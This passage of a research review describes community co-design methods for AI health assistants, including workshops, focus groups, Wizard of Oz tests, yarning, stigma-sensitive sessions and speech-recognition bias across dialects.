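Cost was a major worry. One participant asked whether to put "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread". Some older people feared that a cleverer machine would replace them as guides to the young, and one insisted that older people must have a say too. Musicians worried about software that copies voices, but dancers felt fairly safe.

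Eighteen people came to the second workshop, on day two, which introduced speculative design. Each group received a "what if" question about its own field and built a model of its favourite idea. One group, worried about crime, designed a home with a fingerprint scanner at the door that alerts the household when someone tries to get in. The farming group designed a system to clean dishwater for use on crops.

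The education group designed StreetWise, a voice-operated app that would work offline and print out a study plan or the steps for a job application. It would speak Afrikaaps, the home language of most participants. Some people regard Afrikaaps as a dialect or slang form of Afrikaans, and others as a separate language. Schools in Ocean View teach English and Afrikaans, and participants said AI systems left Afrikaaps out completely.

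The third and last workshop was for the whole community. The organisers postponed it to February so they could analyse the first two and fit the partner's schedule. Twelve people came. An artist brought a chatbot called Jongetjie ("young man"), which answered in Afrikaaps, and people tested it with questions such as when the next pension payment was due. Two groups then listed problems in Ocean View and designed an AI system to help with them.

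One group designed AlvinBot, which shares its name with the partner's founder. It would work offline and offer free information, lessons and help with writing a CV. The other group designed Dinges, a translator that understands local culture. Users could type or speak to it in either English or Afrikaaps, and choose a male or female voice. It would also help them deal with government offices and navigate streets that existing maps miss.

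The designs became more useful to a developer as the workshops went on. On the first day people mostly described AI in general terms, but by the third they had specified languages, ways of using the system and a list of services. A survey that asked people to rank features chosen by the researchers could easily miss the repeated requests for offline use and Afrikaaps.

Half the participants had left by then, however. Oluwatuyi and colleagues attribute this mainly to caring duties and irregular work, and the low pay probably contributed. They chose not to replace people who left, because newcomers would have missed the training. As a result, the final designs came from people with free weekends, and a carer or shift worker might have wanted something else. All the participants also had some connection to the partner organisations.

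The prompts also steered people towards AI. One participant pointed out that Ocean View had only one high school and that many pupils left early to support their families. The group had been asked to imagine a technology, so it proposed an app. Oluwatuyi and colleagues accept that future sessions should leave room for other solutions. Their account of the second day includes only the ideas that contributed to each group's chosen design, so readers cannot see what participants suggested and then dropped.

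### Imagining a system that people may reject

Speculative design can also help people to criticise a product before it exists. In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 24 American care workers about an imaginary system for older people's homes. Sensors would monitor for signs of trouble, such as a risk of falling. A voice assistant would advise the older person, and an app would send alerts to the care worker and offer training. Eighteen participants were home care aides, all of them Pacific Islanders, and six were nursing assistants, who work in care facilities.

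The home aides and nursing assistants met separately, in two sessions of about three hours each. They practised on "Toilet Buddy", an imaginary toilet that monitors its user's nutrition and stress. Each person had to improve it first with magic, then with technology from 100 years ago, and finally in a way that would get them fired. The first two prompts stop people worrying about what engineers can do, and the third brings out conflicts with their employers.

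Participants then wrote the care system's likely benefits and harms on cards, changed the design to prevent a harm without losing a benefit, and acted out situations in which both occurred. The researchers had left flaws in the prototype screens to give participants something to criticise. They told participants that nobody was grading them and that they were free to reject the technology. They also asked participants to consider the effects on themselves, because care workers tend to put their clients first.

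The home aides expected that they would have to learn the system, explain it to reluctant clients and take the blame when it went wrong. One had already been blamed when an unfamiliar heated toilet burned a client. Another interrupted the brainstorming to ask whether the system would take away her job. Recordings might document bad working conditions, but an employer could also misread them. A test with only older people would probably have missed much of this.

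Green and colleagues made taking part easier than it was in Ocean View. They paid $35 an hour plus $100 for completing both days, and scheduled sessions for weekday evenings or weekend mornings. They gave Spanish speakers a Spanish-speaking facilitator. The home aides spoke Tongan and English and did the activities in English. They occasionally spoke to each other in Tongan, but the researchers left those exchanges out of the analysis. The exchanges may have included remarks that the aides preferred not to make to the facilitators, none of whom was Tongan.

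### Listening to an automated call

When a team already has a prototype, a focus group can react to something specific. Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, wanted to adapt Dora, an assistant made by Ufonia. Dora phones patients a few weeks after cataract surgery, asks about symptoms such as pain and flashing lights, and sends a report to their clinicians. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London plans to test it in ten languages. The new version uses a language model for the conversation, but fixed rules still determine whether the answers are concerning.

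The researchers held one two-hour focus group in May 2025 with seven Turkish-speaking adults, recruited through Derman, a charity for the Kurdish and Turkish community. All had limited English. They had used eye services for reasons including cataracts, diabetic eye disease and a squint, and one was the parent of children with an inherited eye condition.

The group first talked about its experience of care. People described interpreters who arrived late, talked down to them or ended calls abruptly. Many relied on their adult children, who were increasingly busy and sometimes resented helping. Some wanted to discuss their health without relatives or an interpreter listening.

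The moderator then played a recording of Dora calling a Turkish-speaking volunteer and asked for reactions to the voice and style before revealing that the caller was an AI. This let people judge the call before their opinions of AI could influence them, although some may have guessed, since the invitation had mentioned a prototype technology. After a discussion of trust and safety, they listened again, paying attention to tone, pace, accent and clarity.

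People were willing to accept such calls for routine checks but wanted a clinician for anything complex or upsetting. The researchers turned their comments into a ten-point checklist for a good call:

1. The health service tells the patient in advance to expect it.
2. The caller proves that it is genuine, for example by giving the patient's hospital number.
3. It promises to share the answers only with the clinical team.
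4. It speaks clearly and slowly, in standard Istanbul Turkish.
5. It has a natural voice, and the patient can choose a male or female one.
6. It uses warm, sympathetic wording.
7. It lets the patient ask questions.
8. It understands regional dialects.
9. It works for people with poor sight or limited literacy.
10. It saves the patient time.

The second point would be easy to overlook in an office. One participant usually hung up on automated calls in English, and the group knew about telephone scams. Some patients would hang up before Dora asked its first question, however friendly it sounded.

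The evidence behind the ten points is uneven. The request for slower speech was a direct reaction to the prototype, made after the group heard a call that felt too fast. But nobody in the room spoke to Dora, so they could not find out whether it understood their accents. To illustrate the need for advance notice of a call, Sevgi and colleagues quote someone who had to go to hospital twice because nobody had told them not to eat. That complaint is about medical instructions, so it supports the point only loosely.

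The moderator spoke Turkish but asked the questions in English so that the whole team could follow, and a Derman representative interpreted. Participants knew and trusted Derman, but people who sometimes withhold things from interpreters may have done so here too. Sevgi and colleagues present the list as a starting point and plan to consult other language communities, relatives and interpreters. They also want to reach patients who have no contact with a charity.

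### A person behind the machine

A Wizard of Oz test lets people hold a conversation with an assistant that has not been built yet. Bosco, Shojaei and colleagues used this method to design Lola, a source of information about Alzheimer's disease and other dementias for older African Americans (*Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*, 2024). They had already held seven focus groups with 44 people, then design sessions with the same groups. A community advisory board, made up of community members consulted throughout the project, had helped write Lola's content.

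In spring 2023, 15 African American adults aged 56 to 80 tried three versions of Lola at three stations, for 30 minutes each. The researchers varied the order so that it would have less effect on people's opinions. Participants thought aloud as they carried out two tasks at each station:

- With the mobile app, they looked for tips on dressing a relative who resists, and for early signs of Alzheimer's disease.
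- With the chatbot, they looked for a local support group and for help with transport.
- With the voice assistant, they looked for a specialist taking new patients, and checked whether brain health helps to prevent the disease.

The app was a clickable mock-up. For the chatbot, a researcher at a laptop read each message and pasted in a suitable reply from a spreadsheet. For the voice assistant, a researcher pressed buttons to play answers recorded in a synthetic voice. The answers came from a wireless speaker while a phone showed a message that Lola was listening.

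With all three versions, people wanted to save the information and share it with family and friends. They also wanted to know where it came from and who they could contact. Several trusted their church more than any other source. People wanted the voice assistant to slow down and repeat itself so they could take notes. One person found the chatbot's text too small, and another objected to pressing "10 or 12 buttons" in the app.

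These are useful instructions for a developer, and most would apply whatever software ran the assistant. The test is a much weaker guide to whether people would trust the finished product. Lola never misheard anyone, because a person was listening, whereas the Google Home speaker in Chicago and Detroit often did. Bosco and colleagues acknowledge that the human listener may have made participants' opinions more favourable. The study also cannot show which version is best, because each had different tasks.

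However, an operator can make mistakes on purpose, as in Wenzel et al.'s experiment. A team could do the same with Lola and see whether people rephrase the question, ask for help or give up. This would teach the team more about how the assistant should recover from an error. The team should tell participants afterwards that the errors were deliberate, so that they do not blame themselves.

Teams testing a text chatbot now have less need for a hidden operator, because they can connect a language model to their reference content and let people try that. A hidden operator is still useful for speech when no speech recogniser works well for the community's dialect. Using one also gives teams full control over medical answers that they have not finished checking.

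### Polite answers and gratuitous concurrence

In all these formats, people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. This rose to five times when the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator.

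The sizes may differ elsewhere, but it is common for a university researcher to visit a poor district, pay people for their time and ask whether they like the new assistant. Praise under those conditions is weak evidence, while criticism deserves more weight because it is harder to give. A team can also show people two versions without saying which one is its own.

Green and colleagues invited participants to reject the technology, and Sevgi and colleagues asked theirs to disagree and raise concerns. In the Ocean View study, local staff helped to run each group. These are sensible precautions, but none of the three studies compared sessions with and without them. Participants may also feel pressure when local staff are involved, since they may not want to disappoint someone they will see again.

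Direct questions can also produce misleading answers. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) explains that Indigenous people in Australia tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive. Some answer "yes" to a non-Indigenous questioner even if they have not fully understood the question, which linguists call "gratuitous concurrence". Someone who answers "yes" to "Would you use this at home?" may only be being polite, so the answer is not reliable evidence of support.

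The same habit could affect the answers people give the assistant itself. If a health assistant asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms, people might say yes out of politeness. Whether people respond to a machine this way is an open question, but a team can look for it in early sessions by asking people to explain their answers in their own words.

### Yarning

Yarning is an Aboriginal form of storytelling and conversation, often in a group, that some researchers use instead of an interview. *Decolonising qualitative research with respectful, reciprocal, and responsible research practice* (Kennedy, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) reviews its use in health research. It often begins with a social yarn, in which people get to know each other and may talk about family or where they come from. In the research yarn that follows, participants tell stories from their own lives. The researcher has a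 list of topics but no fixed questions, and listens for the topics as the conversation moves.

At a clinic planning a telephone assistant, for example, the researcher might invite stories about getting help when someone in the family was ill. One story could reveal that people hang up when a recorded voice answers, or that a niece makes all the calls, which the researcher would not have known to ask about. Participants also decide how much to disclose, which is one reason researchers consider yarning safer for sensitive subjects. Hutchinson and colleagues add that people feel less self-conscious in a group than alone with a researcher.

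Yarning depends on relationships and the customs of the people involved, not only on a relaxed manner. *Indigenous Culture and Health in UDRH Research* calls for Indigenous governance at every stage of the research, but practice often falls short of this. Of the 46 studies that Kennedy and colleagues reviewed, only 11 reported Indigenous leadership, and about half reported that Indigenous people had helped collect the data. Many reported using yarning but gave few details. The review did not compare yarning with ordinary interviews, so the case for it rests on cultural knowledge and researchers' experience.

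Open yarning can also draw out more sensitive material than a project should keep. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. Two of the researchers had used open yarning in an earlier project and heard stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide. They kept those recordings private. For recordings that would go to Google and perhaps to the public, they used prompts and storyboards on general topics instead of open yarning. An Indigenous-owned company designed these materials, and the plan was for Indigenous staff to remove anything culturally unsafe before sharing the data.

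A team should therefore decide who will receive the recordings before choosing a format. Yarning could still suit an early design session if the researchers take notes and let the community partner control them.

### What small groups miss

Even a well-run session can miss a concern because nobody who has it attends, or because those who have it don't mention it. A simple calculation shows how likely this is.

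Suppose that a share *p* of the community holds a concern, and that a person who holds it mentions it with probability *q*. The chance that one randomly chosen person raises the concern is *pq*, so the chance that this person does not is 1 − *pq*. For *n* people, the chance that nobody raises it is (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person does is therefore:

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

Imagine that one resident in ten shares a phone with a relative and worries that the relative will see messages from the clinic's assistant. Then *p* is 10%, and the chance that the team hears about the problem is as follows:

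| People in the session | Everyone with the concern mentions it (*q* = 1) | Each has a 50% chance of mentioning it (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 30% |
| 13 | 75% | 49% |
| 24 | 92% | 71% |

With a group of seven, the size of the Turkish focus group, the team has only slightly more than a 50% chance of hearing the concern, even when everyone speaks freely. For a 95% chance, it would need 29 people if *q* is 1 and 59 if *q* is 0.5.

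The calculation assumes that the team picks people at random from a large community, each person decides independently whether to speak, and *q* is the same for everyone who holds the concern. It also assumes that the facilitators notice and record what people say. Real sessions break most of these assumptions. Friends recruited through one organisation tend to share the same worries, so 24 of them may reveal less than 24 strangers would. If a respected person dismisses a topic early on, everyone who cares about it may stay silent.

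People rarely drop out at random either. If Ocean View had lost participants at random, the fall from 24 people to 12 would have cut the chance of hearing this concern from 92% to 72%, with *q* at 1. But people left because of caring duties and irregular work, so the chance of hearing carers' and shift workers' concerns probably fell further.

Researchers disagree about how useful such formulas are. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* cites earlier work that used the same reasoning to show that small samples find only the most common themes. It also cites studies in which 12 to 16 interviews were enough to reach "saturation", the point at which further interviews add little new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* argues that a calculation based on random selection does not describe what most qualitative researchers do, because they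 choose participants deliberately.

In the simulations in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, deliberate selection found rarely mentioned themes far more efficiently than random selection did. A team that suspects shared phones are a problem can invite several people who share one, which makes the problem more likely to come up. This works only for concerns the team can anticipate, so the team should keep some places for people whose views it cannot guess.

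Making it easier to speak can help as much as recruiting more people. If *p* is 10%, 12 people who all speak freely have a 72% chance of raising the concern, about the same as 24 people who each have a 50% chance of mentioning it. A private conversation after the session, or an anonymous comment card, costs much less than recruiting another 12 participants. If one person then mentions the shared phone, the team knows the problem exists but still has to find out how many others have it.

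## Working with stigma and sensitive subjects

Stigma is the disgrace that people attach to a condition, a behaviour or a group. People can lose a job or a friend over drug use, HIV or homelessness, so they have stronger reasons to stay silent about these than about something merely awkward, such as sharing a phone. Stigma keeps participants in a design session from saying what they need. It also shapes what they need, which might be an assistant that hides its notifications and never asks for a real name.

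### Shame, exposure and stereotypes

Stigma can silence people in several ways, and a change that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Because shame is a feeling about oneself, someone ashamed of an infection may avoid mentioning it even to a stranger who will never repeat it. Wording can make the shame worse. A participant in *OpenBloom* (Hua, Daruka and colleagues, 2026), a study of reproductive health education, objected to the words "clean" and "dirty" in testing for sexually transmitted infections.

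Fear of exposure concerns what other people will do if they find out. In *Formative evaluation of the acceptance of HIV prevention Artificial Intelligence chatbots*, Ndenkeh, Aidoo-Frimpong and colleagues (2025) asked Black gay and bisexual men in the Southern United States about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. One man had left his PrEP bottle on the nightstand when friends were in his room, "and I saw the looks". He may have felt no shame himself, and a plain bottle might have helped him where gentler wording would not have.

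People may also fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Some of the men thought that taking PrEP would make them look promiscuous, a common prejudice about gay men. Older people are stereotyped as helpless. The title of *They Make Us Old Before We're Old* (Estrada and colleagues, 2024) comes from a man in San Francisco who thought many services for older people had that effect. Even a tactful, secure assistant can provoke this fear if its makers advertise it only to the stigmatised group.

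### Four days in the Tenderloin

So and colleagues ran their workshop at the Curry Senior Center in the Tenderloin, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a long history of LGBTQ+ activism and high rates of poverty, sex work and drug use. The centre's staff recruited 13 people, many of whom had attended its technology classes. Their average age was 70, and six identified as LGBTQ+ in a survey. Everyone who disclosed their income reported less than $50,000 a year.

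The researchers spent four months adapting an existing six-hour workshop with the centre, which thought six hours was too long for one sitting. They held four 90-minute sessions in a single week, with Wednesday off. They enlarged the print, simplified the language and assigned a researcher to help a blind artist build models. They paid people after each session and added a bonus for attending all four, which ten people did.

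The first day was about Toilet Buddy, the imaginary monitoring toilet that Green and colleagues later used with care workers. In this version, the senior centre had installed it in every bathroom. The scenario is deliberately provocative, partly to make people more comfortable with sensitive subjects. Participants gasped or laughed, and one shouted "Too much information!" They then used craft materials to change the toilet, and two proposed smashing it. The prompts for this activity were much the same as those the care workers later followed.

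The other three days were about an imaginary voice device that talks like a person and offers company. A doctor has programmed it to ask about the user's health and send back the answers. On the second day, teams picked a use for it, such as monitoring the vital signs of someone living alone, and listed benefits and harms. On the third day, they built changes to prevent the harms. On the last day, they took turns relating the scenario to their own lives, discussed who would be excited or worried, and designed changes that reduced a harm without losing a benefit.

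The participants made more than 50 prototypes. An object gave them a way to raise a subject without explaining why it mattered to them:

- **Drug use:** One man made a wand to flush a "purple haze", a reference to past drug use, out of his body before the toilet could analyse it.
- **Sex:** Participants imagined the toilet revealing infections to the rest of the centre, and one had it warn people not to sleep with a neighbour who had crabs.
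- **Isolation:** A woman with no family contact wanted the voice device to connect her to her carer and doctor. If she went missing, she expected her landlord to assume that she had abandoned her flat or had a psychiatric episode.
- **Dementia:** The same woman said she sometimes could not find words and felt she was losing her mind. Another participant suggested a "repeat mode" that would patiently tell her things again.

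Participants spoke about only some of these subjects from personal experience. Several designed features for LGBTQ+ users, but none of the six LGBTQ+ participants described their own experience of being LGBTQ+. Stories of overdoses and refused welfare checks were about friends or friends' relatives.

It is hard to tell how much the prototypes contributed to this openness, because So and colleagues also credit the familiar setting and had no comparison group that talked without prototypes. They mention an earlier workshop, also at a community centre, where low-income older African Americans preferred to discuss the community's health rather than their own. Participants rated the Tenderloin workshop 9.56 out of 10 on average, but people who enjoyed it may still have held back what mattered most.

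### Conflicts over private information

Drug use led to the most difficult design conflict. A doctor who knows that a patient uses drugs is less likely to make a wrong diagnosis, but participants feared that the information could reach employers and insurers. One woman worried that hackers might plant a false urine result in the record of someone in recovery.

Participants proposed several forms of protection. One prototype stopped the device from recognising drug use. A woman's prototype had separate buttons for sending medical information to doctors and financial information to bankers. Another participant wanted to know who had received his data and what they had done with it.

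These ideas protect people to different degrees. If the device never records drug use, nobody can leak it, but the doctor doesn't learn about it. Separate buttons let the doctor know, but the user has no control over the record after that. A report on who has seen the data may come too late to prevent harm. A cautious design would record nothing about drugs by default and ask permission before sending anything the user chooses to disclose.

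So and colleagues suggest a discreet switch or code phrase to tell the device who is in the room. The device might offer everything when the user is alone, hold back therapy when a trusted person is present, and ask for extra proof of identity when someone untrusted is there. Nobody has tested this with the participants, and a controlling relative might learn the phrase.

Participants also disagreed about reminders. A woman who used a wheelchair liked the idea of a device that would challenge her if she falsely claimed to have changed her underwear. A man in another group did not want the toilet to "nag". The same reminder can feel like help or judgement, so users need to be able to turn it off.

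An assistant can avoid some of these problems by not labelling people. For example, So and colleagues suggest that it could ask every user whether they have eaten today and direct anyone who has not to local food services, instead of trying to identify who is homeless or isolated. They also warn that a "non-judgmental" device can mislead people, because even if it never sounds shocked, the people who receive its data can still judge the user.

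### What people wanted from HIV chatbots

Ndenkeh and colleagues recruited 21 men through dating apps and WhatsApp groups and held five online focus groups in February and March 2024. The men kept their cameras off, used pseudonyms and received $25 each. The facilitator first asked what stopped people from taking PrEP, then what a chatbot could do about it.

Many of their requests were responses to stigma. They wanted anonymous conversations that nobody would store or share. They wanted the chatbot on Instagram and Tinder as well as on gay dating apps such as Grindr, so that PrEP would not seem to be only for gay men. They also asked for practical help, such as ordering HIV test kits, finding discounts for people without insurance, and reaching a person when the chatbot could not answer.

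Some of these requests conflict. One participant wanted the chatbot to pass on a man's question so that someone could contact him later, but a chatbot that stores nothing cannot do this. A chatbot could instead ask for a phone number only when a man wants to be contacted, and delete it after the call. Another participant thought people would use the chatbot more if it felt less like AI, but the people Nadarzynski and colleagues interviewed in the UK wanted to know from the start who had made a chatbot and what it could not do. A chatbot can speak naturally and still be open about being software.

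The men had no chatbot to try, so they could only predict what they would want from one. The study recruited all of them through dating apps and WhatsApp groups, so it probably missed men who avoid those apps and groups for fear of exposure.

In southern Africa, similar discussions led to a working assistant. *Co-designing trust* (Cooper, Frade and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI companion for HIV prevention made by the technology organisation Audere. In South Africa, young women discussed the idea in a workshop, and others gave feedback in short sessions at mobile service points. In Zimbabwe, a two-day workshop brought together sex workers, women who sell sex but do not call themselves sex workers, clinicians, peer workers and government officials.

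The South African feedback led Audere to change the companion's tone, navigation and privacy features, including its use of emojis and false names. The Zimbabwean workshop identified a need for local languages and for referrals to services that would not stigmatise the women. In tests with 90 South African women and girls aged 15 to 24, the companion scored 88.1 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which 68 is the usual benchmark. Cooper and colleagues, several of whom work for Audere, say the repeated feedback contributed to this score. They give no score for an earlier version, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

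In *Self-Care from Anywhere*, Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues (2026) tested the companion with 97 young women in the South African province of Gauteng, possibly including some of the same people. It scored 87.7 for usability. Before and after using it, the women also answered six questions about their intention to seek HIV care, but none of the averages changed by a statistically significant amount. Many of the women may already have been in contact with care, which would have left less room for improvement.

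The 11 women living with HIV gave the companion a score of 79.3, compared with 88.8 among HIV-negative women. The group was too small to be sure of the difference, but Audere still added more material on treatment, mental health and social support for people living with HIV.

The young women valued the false names and the option to delete a conversation. One preferred the companion to nurses because it "does not have an attitude". But anonymity caused problems for the health workers who would follow up on the conversations. If a woman came back under a new name, they might create a second record and miss her history. A reusable private code might link her visits without revealing who she was, but she could lose it or someone else could find it.

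Audere has since reached far more people. Tata (2026) reports that 9,310 young people signed up for its chatbot Aimee between March and November 2025. Of the 4,643 clients who used its AI companion, 45% then tested for HIV and 19% started or renewed PrEP. Some would have done so anyway, so these figures do not measure the chatbot's effect. A user of Aimee's successor, Self-Cav, told Daily Maverick (2025) that young women who have sex get "judgement and weird looks", but she could ask the AI as many questions as she wanted.

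*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* (Humphries, Msimango and colleagues, 2026) found that a counselling chatbot's privacy did not make up for its weak relationship with users. In 2024, 44 men who have sex with men and transgender women in KwaZulu-Natal, all with symptoms of depression, tried the chatbot, and 34 of them also saw a human counsellor, with the order of the two randomised. Participants liked the chatbot's privacy but complained of limited rapport, slow replies and repetition. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models should be faster and less repetitive. It is less clear whether they can build a relationship that people value as much as one with a counsellor.

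### Why facts may not be enough

Hua and colleagues built OpenBloom, an app that uses a language model to turn an article about reproductive health into a summary and a multiple-choice quiz. They recruited 34 people, mostly students and mostly women, to try the app and discuss it. Eight took part in two focus groups.

One woman's mother had told her to wash her hair during her period because menstruation made her "dirty". She knew this was untrue but still washed her hair as a cultural practice. An assistant that corrected her would tell her nothing new and might seem to insult her family.

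All eight focus group members preferred questions to direct corrections, which they thought made people defensive. They suggested acknowledging that many people hold a belief before asking how it became so common. They also liked questions about imaginary situations, such as what to say to a friend who is afraid to take a pregnancy test. These let people discuss the subject without revealing anything about themselves.

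The app rarely asked questions like these. Most of its questions were reworded sentences from the article, and some were about trivial details such as the author. Participants found the language neutral and inoffensive, but many found the questions superficial. Hua and colleagues conclude that neutral facts are not enough to remove stigma, because stigma also depends on people's values and experiences.

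They did not measure stigma before and after people used the app, so this conclusion rests on what participants said. They cite a randomised trial in Tanzania that gives it some support. In that trial, lessons built around questions improved teenagers' decisions about reproductive health, and their comfort discussing it, more than conventional teaching did. The app also gave the language model fairly simple instructions. A developer could tell the model to write the kinds of questions the focus groups wanted, so the app's superficial quizzes are weak evidence about what current models can do.

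Some participants in Hua and colleagues' study wanted examples that explicitly included LGBTQ+ people, but participants in Ndenkeh and colleagues' study did not want PrEP advertised as a gay medicine. An assistant can meet both requests by inviting everyone to ask about sexual health, then including gay and transgender people in its examples and answering their questions in detail.

### A group or a private conversation

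A group can make a stigmatised subject feel ordinary. When the woman in the Tenderloin described her memory loss, others responded with ideas for helping her. But a facilitator cannot guarantee that everyone will keep what they hear private, and people from the same neighbourhood will meet again. The Tenderloin participants worried about gossip at the senior centre.

A private interview reduces that risk, but it can feel like a medical appointment, and the participant never hears that others have the same problem. Researchers can add individual interviews after the workshop, as So and colleagues suggest. Offering one to everybody is safer, because a person singled out for an interview may appear to have something to hide.

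It also matters who else is in the group. A gay man who talks about his own experience in a mixed group has to come out, whereas everyone already knows in a group recruited for gay men. Attending such a group can still reveal that he is gay to anyone who sees who attends. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a 2026 review, describes 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers who helped Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation, improve its chatbot Roo. They found its tone clinical and wanted more content for transgender people and for different kinds of relationship. Their feedback was much more specific than anything the Tenderloin participants said about LGBTQ+ users.

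### Speaking for oneself or for others

Asking what "people like me" might need lets participants share what they know without admitting that it applies to them. This is probably the easiest way to begin, and it led participants in the Tenderloin discussions to talk about overdoses and loneliness.

The drawback is that the team cannot tell whether participants are speaking from experience or guessing. Participants may also accept things for other people that they would reject for themselves. The Tenderloin group wanted to be invisible to the voice device, but some members proposed implants for homeless people, who might lose a phone. They also proposed a video feed of a homeless person's tent to protect that person's belongings. One participant designed a camera that would check whether carers left with more money than they had brought, and lock the door if they did.

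A bisexual woman in the group imagined a telepathic device that would detect other people's sexual orientation, because people hate being asked. So and colleagues see this idea as a way to make social contact more inclusive. But a working version would expose everyone who has chosen to keep their orientation private, including other members of the group.

When a designer proposes a device for homeless people, a facilitator can ask whether the designer would accept it in their own home. If not, the idea may still point to a real problem, such as theft from tents, but the team should discuss that problem with homeless people before building a solution.

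### Anonymity

Participants in Ndenkeh and colleagues' study could talk about sex with their cameras off and under false names. Taking part remotely also helps people who live far from a clinic or fear being seen entering one. But an acquaintance could still recognise a participant's voice, and someone at home could overhear.

Anonymity also makes it harder to help participants in distress. The facilitator cannot see that someone is crying when their camera is off, and may not know whom to call if that person suddenly leaves. One compromise is for a single staff member to hold the participants' contact details, separately from the records of what they say.

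Recordings can also identify participants. In the Tenderloin, every participant had a microphone and every table had a camera, and the researchers reminded people of this before each session. Hua and colleagues took notes in their focus groups instead of recording. Notes are less likely to identify someone, but they lose the exact words and depend on what the note-taker considers important.

### A peer as facilitator

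A facilitator who shares the participants' experience may need less explanation and seem less likely to judge. In *Mpox awareness and access barriers among transgender and intersex communities in Kenya*, Njuguna (2025) reports that peer-led sessions about mpox, a viral disease, made people in Nairobi's informal settlements more trusting and more willing to discuss symptoms. Njuguna did not compare these sessions with ones led by outsiders.

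Answers given to health staff can be hard to interpret. In Malawi, Likumbo, Moses and colleagues (2025) had hospital ombudsmen and health workers ask 797 clinic clients about stigma around PrEP. Every client described the clinic as welcoming, and 91% reported no discrimination. Yet 89% said staff had advised them to be monogamous, and 22% had to raise the subject of PrEP themselves. Clients may not have regarded this as discrimination, or they may have been reluctant to criticise a clinic to its own staff.

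A peer has disadvantages too. They may know the participant's family or former partners, and hearing about painful events similar to their own may upset them. Some people would rather talk to a stranger. One young woman told Bokolo and colleagues that she was more comfortable answering the companion's questions because she did not know it. Another said a friend would have asked how she could do such a thing.

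Humphries and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewers' education and gender identity may have made participants less open, while a shared culture may have helped. A team can let participants choose between a peer and an outsider as their interviewer, or bring in a trained peer from another district.

### Support after the session

Design activities can upset people even when the assistant is imaginary. In Bokolo and colleagues' study, 41 young women took a simulated HIV self-test and received a made-up result. The researchers excluded women who had reported living with HIV from this exercise to avoid distressing them. In a focus group afterwards, one participant asked what would happen if she killed herself after a test, and pointed out that a doctor could arrange counselling.

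There is a strong case for having a counsellor available, especially when a session covers suicide, violence or a recent diagnosis. This costs money and reduces privacy somewhat, because a participant who asks for help may have to give a real name, and in some places staff must report a risk of serious harm. The facilitator should explain these limits on privacy before anyone speaks, even though some people may then say less.

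Offering support only to people who seem distressed can single them out in front of the group. The facilitator can instead give everyone the same list of contacts at the end, including a service not connected to the project or the clinic.

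## Collecting speech so that the assistant understands the community

When a voice assistant mishears someone, it may not detect the mistake and then answers the wrong question, whereas a facilitator in a design session usually notices and asks again. If the speech recogniser often fails on a community's accent or dialect, the team has to find a better one or train one on recordings of people who speak that way. Those people contribute more than an opinion, because a recording can identify them and a company can keep using it for years.

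### How researchers count errors

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). Researchers compare the recogniser's output with a person's transcript of the same recording, and calculate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, *D* the number it drops, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words in the person's transcript.

Suppose a patient says "can I take my pressure pills with juice" and the recogniser writes "can I take pressure bills with the juice". It replaced "pills" with "bills", dropped "my" and added "the". That makes three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%.

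Only "bills" is likely to mislead the assistant, but all three errors count equally. Dropping the "not" from "I am not allergic" would also count as one error. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser sometimes adds more words than the person spoke.

Word error rate can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 79% but a character error rate of only 31% in a test on Yoruba, a Nigerian language in which pitch changes the meaning of a word. Many of the words counted as wrong were nearly right. If a system does not support a language, there is no output to score. Cunningham and colleagues say this can happen to speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole.

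### Why recognisers fail on some dialects

A speech recogniser learns from many hours of recordings paired with transcripts. If few of the recorded speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", it will tend to write "pin" when someone says "pen" that way. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, using recordings made in the American Pacific Northwest. They also give the example of "tess", written when a speaker dropped the final "t" of "test".

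Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that Google's product data contain little natural African American English because Black users code-switch with voice products. Code-switching may help a person complete a request, but it leaves engineers without the dialect data they need to improve the recogniser. Privacy rules also limit what Google can collect.

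Common tests can hide the problem too. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports that North American and British English dominate the recordings behind a widely used public ranking of speech recognisers. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser works well for someone in Lagos.

Transcripts cause a different kind of failure. In African American English, "she be dizzy" means she is often dizzy. A transcriber who doesn't know the dialect, or has been told to use standard grammar, may write "she is dizzy", which means she is dizzy now. A recogniser trained on such transcripts learns to make the same change. If the test transcripts also contain this change, a recogniser gets a worse score for correctly writing "she be dizzy". *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, includes transcribers unfamiliar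 with the dialect among the sources of harm.

In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) report a similar fault in their own South African recordings. One speaker read an English prompt partly in isiZulu, but the reference transcript kept the English words, so the evaluation counted the recogniser's correct isiZulu transcription as an error.

### The gap in 2020 and now

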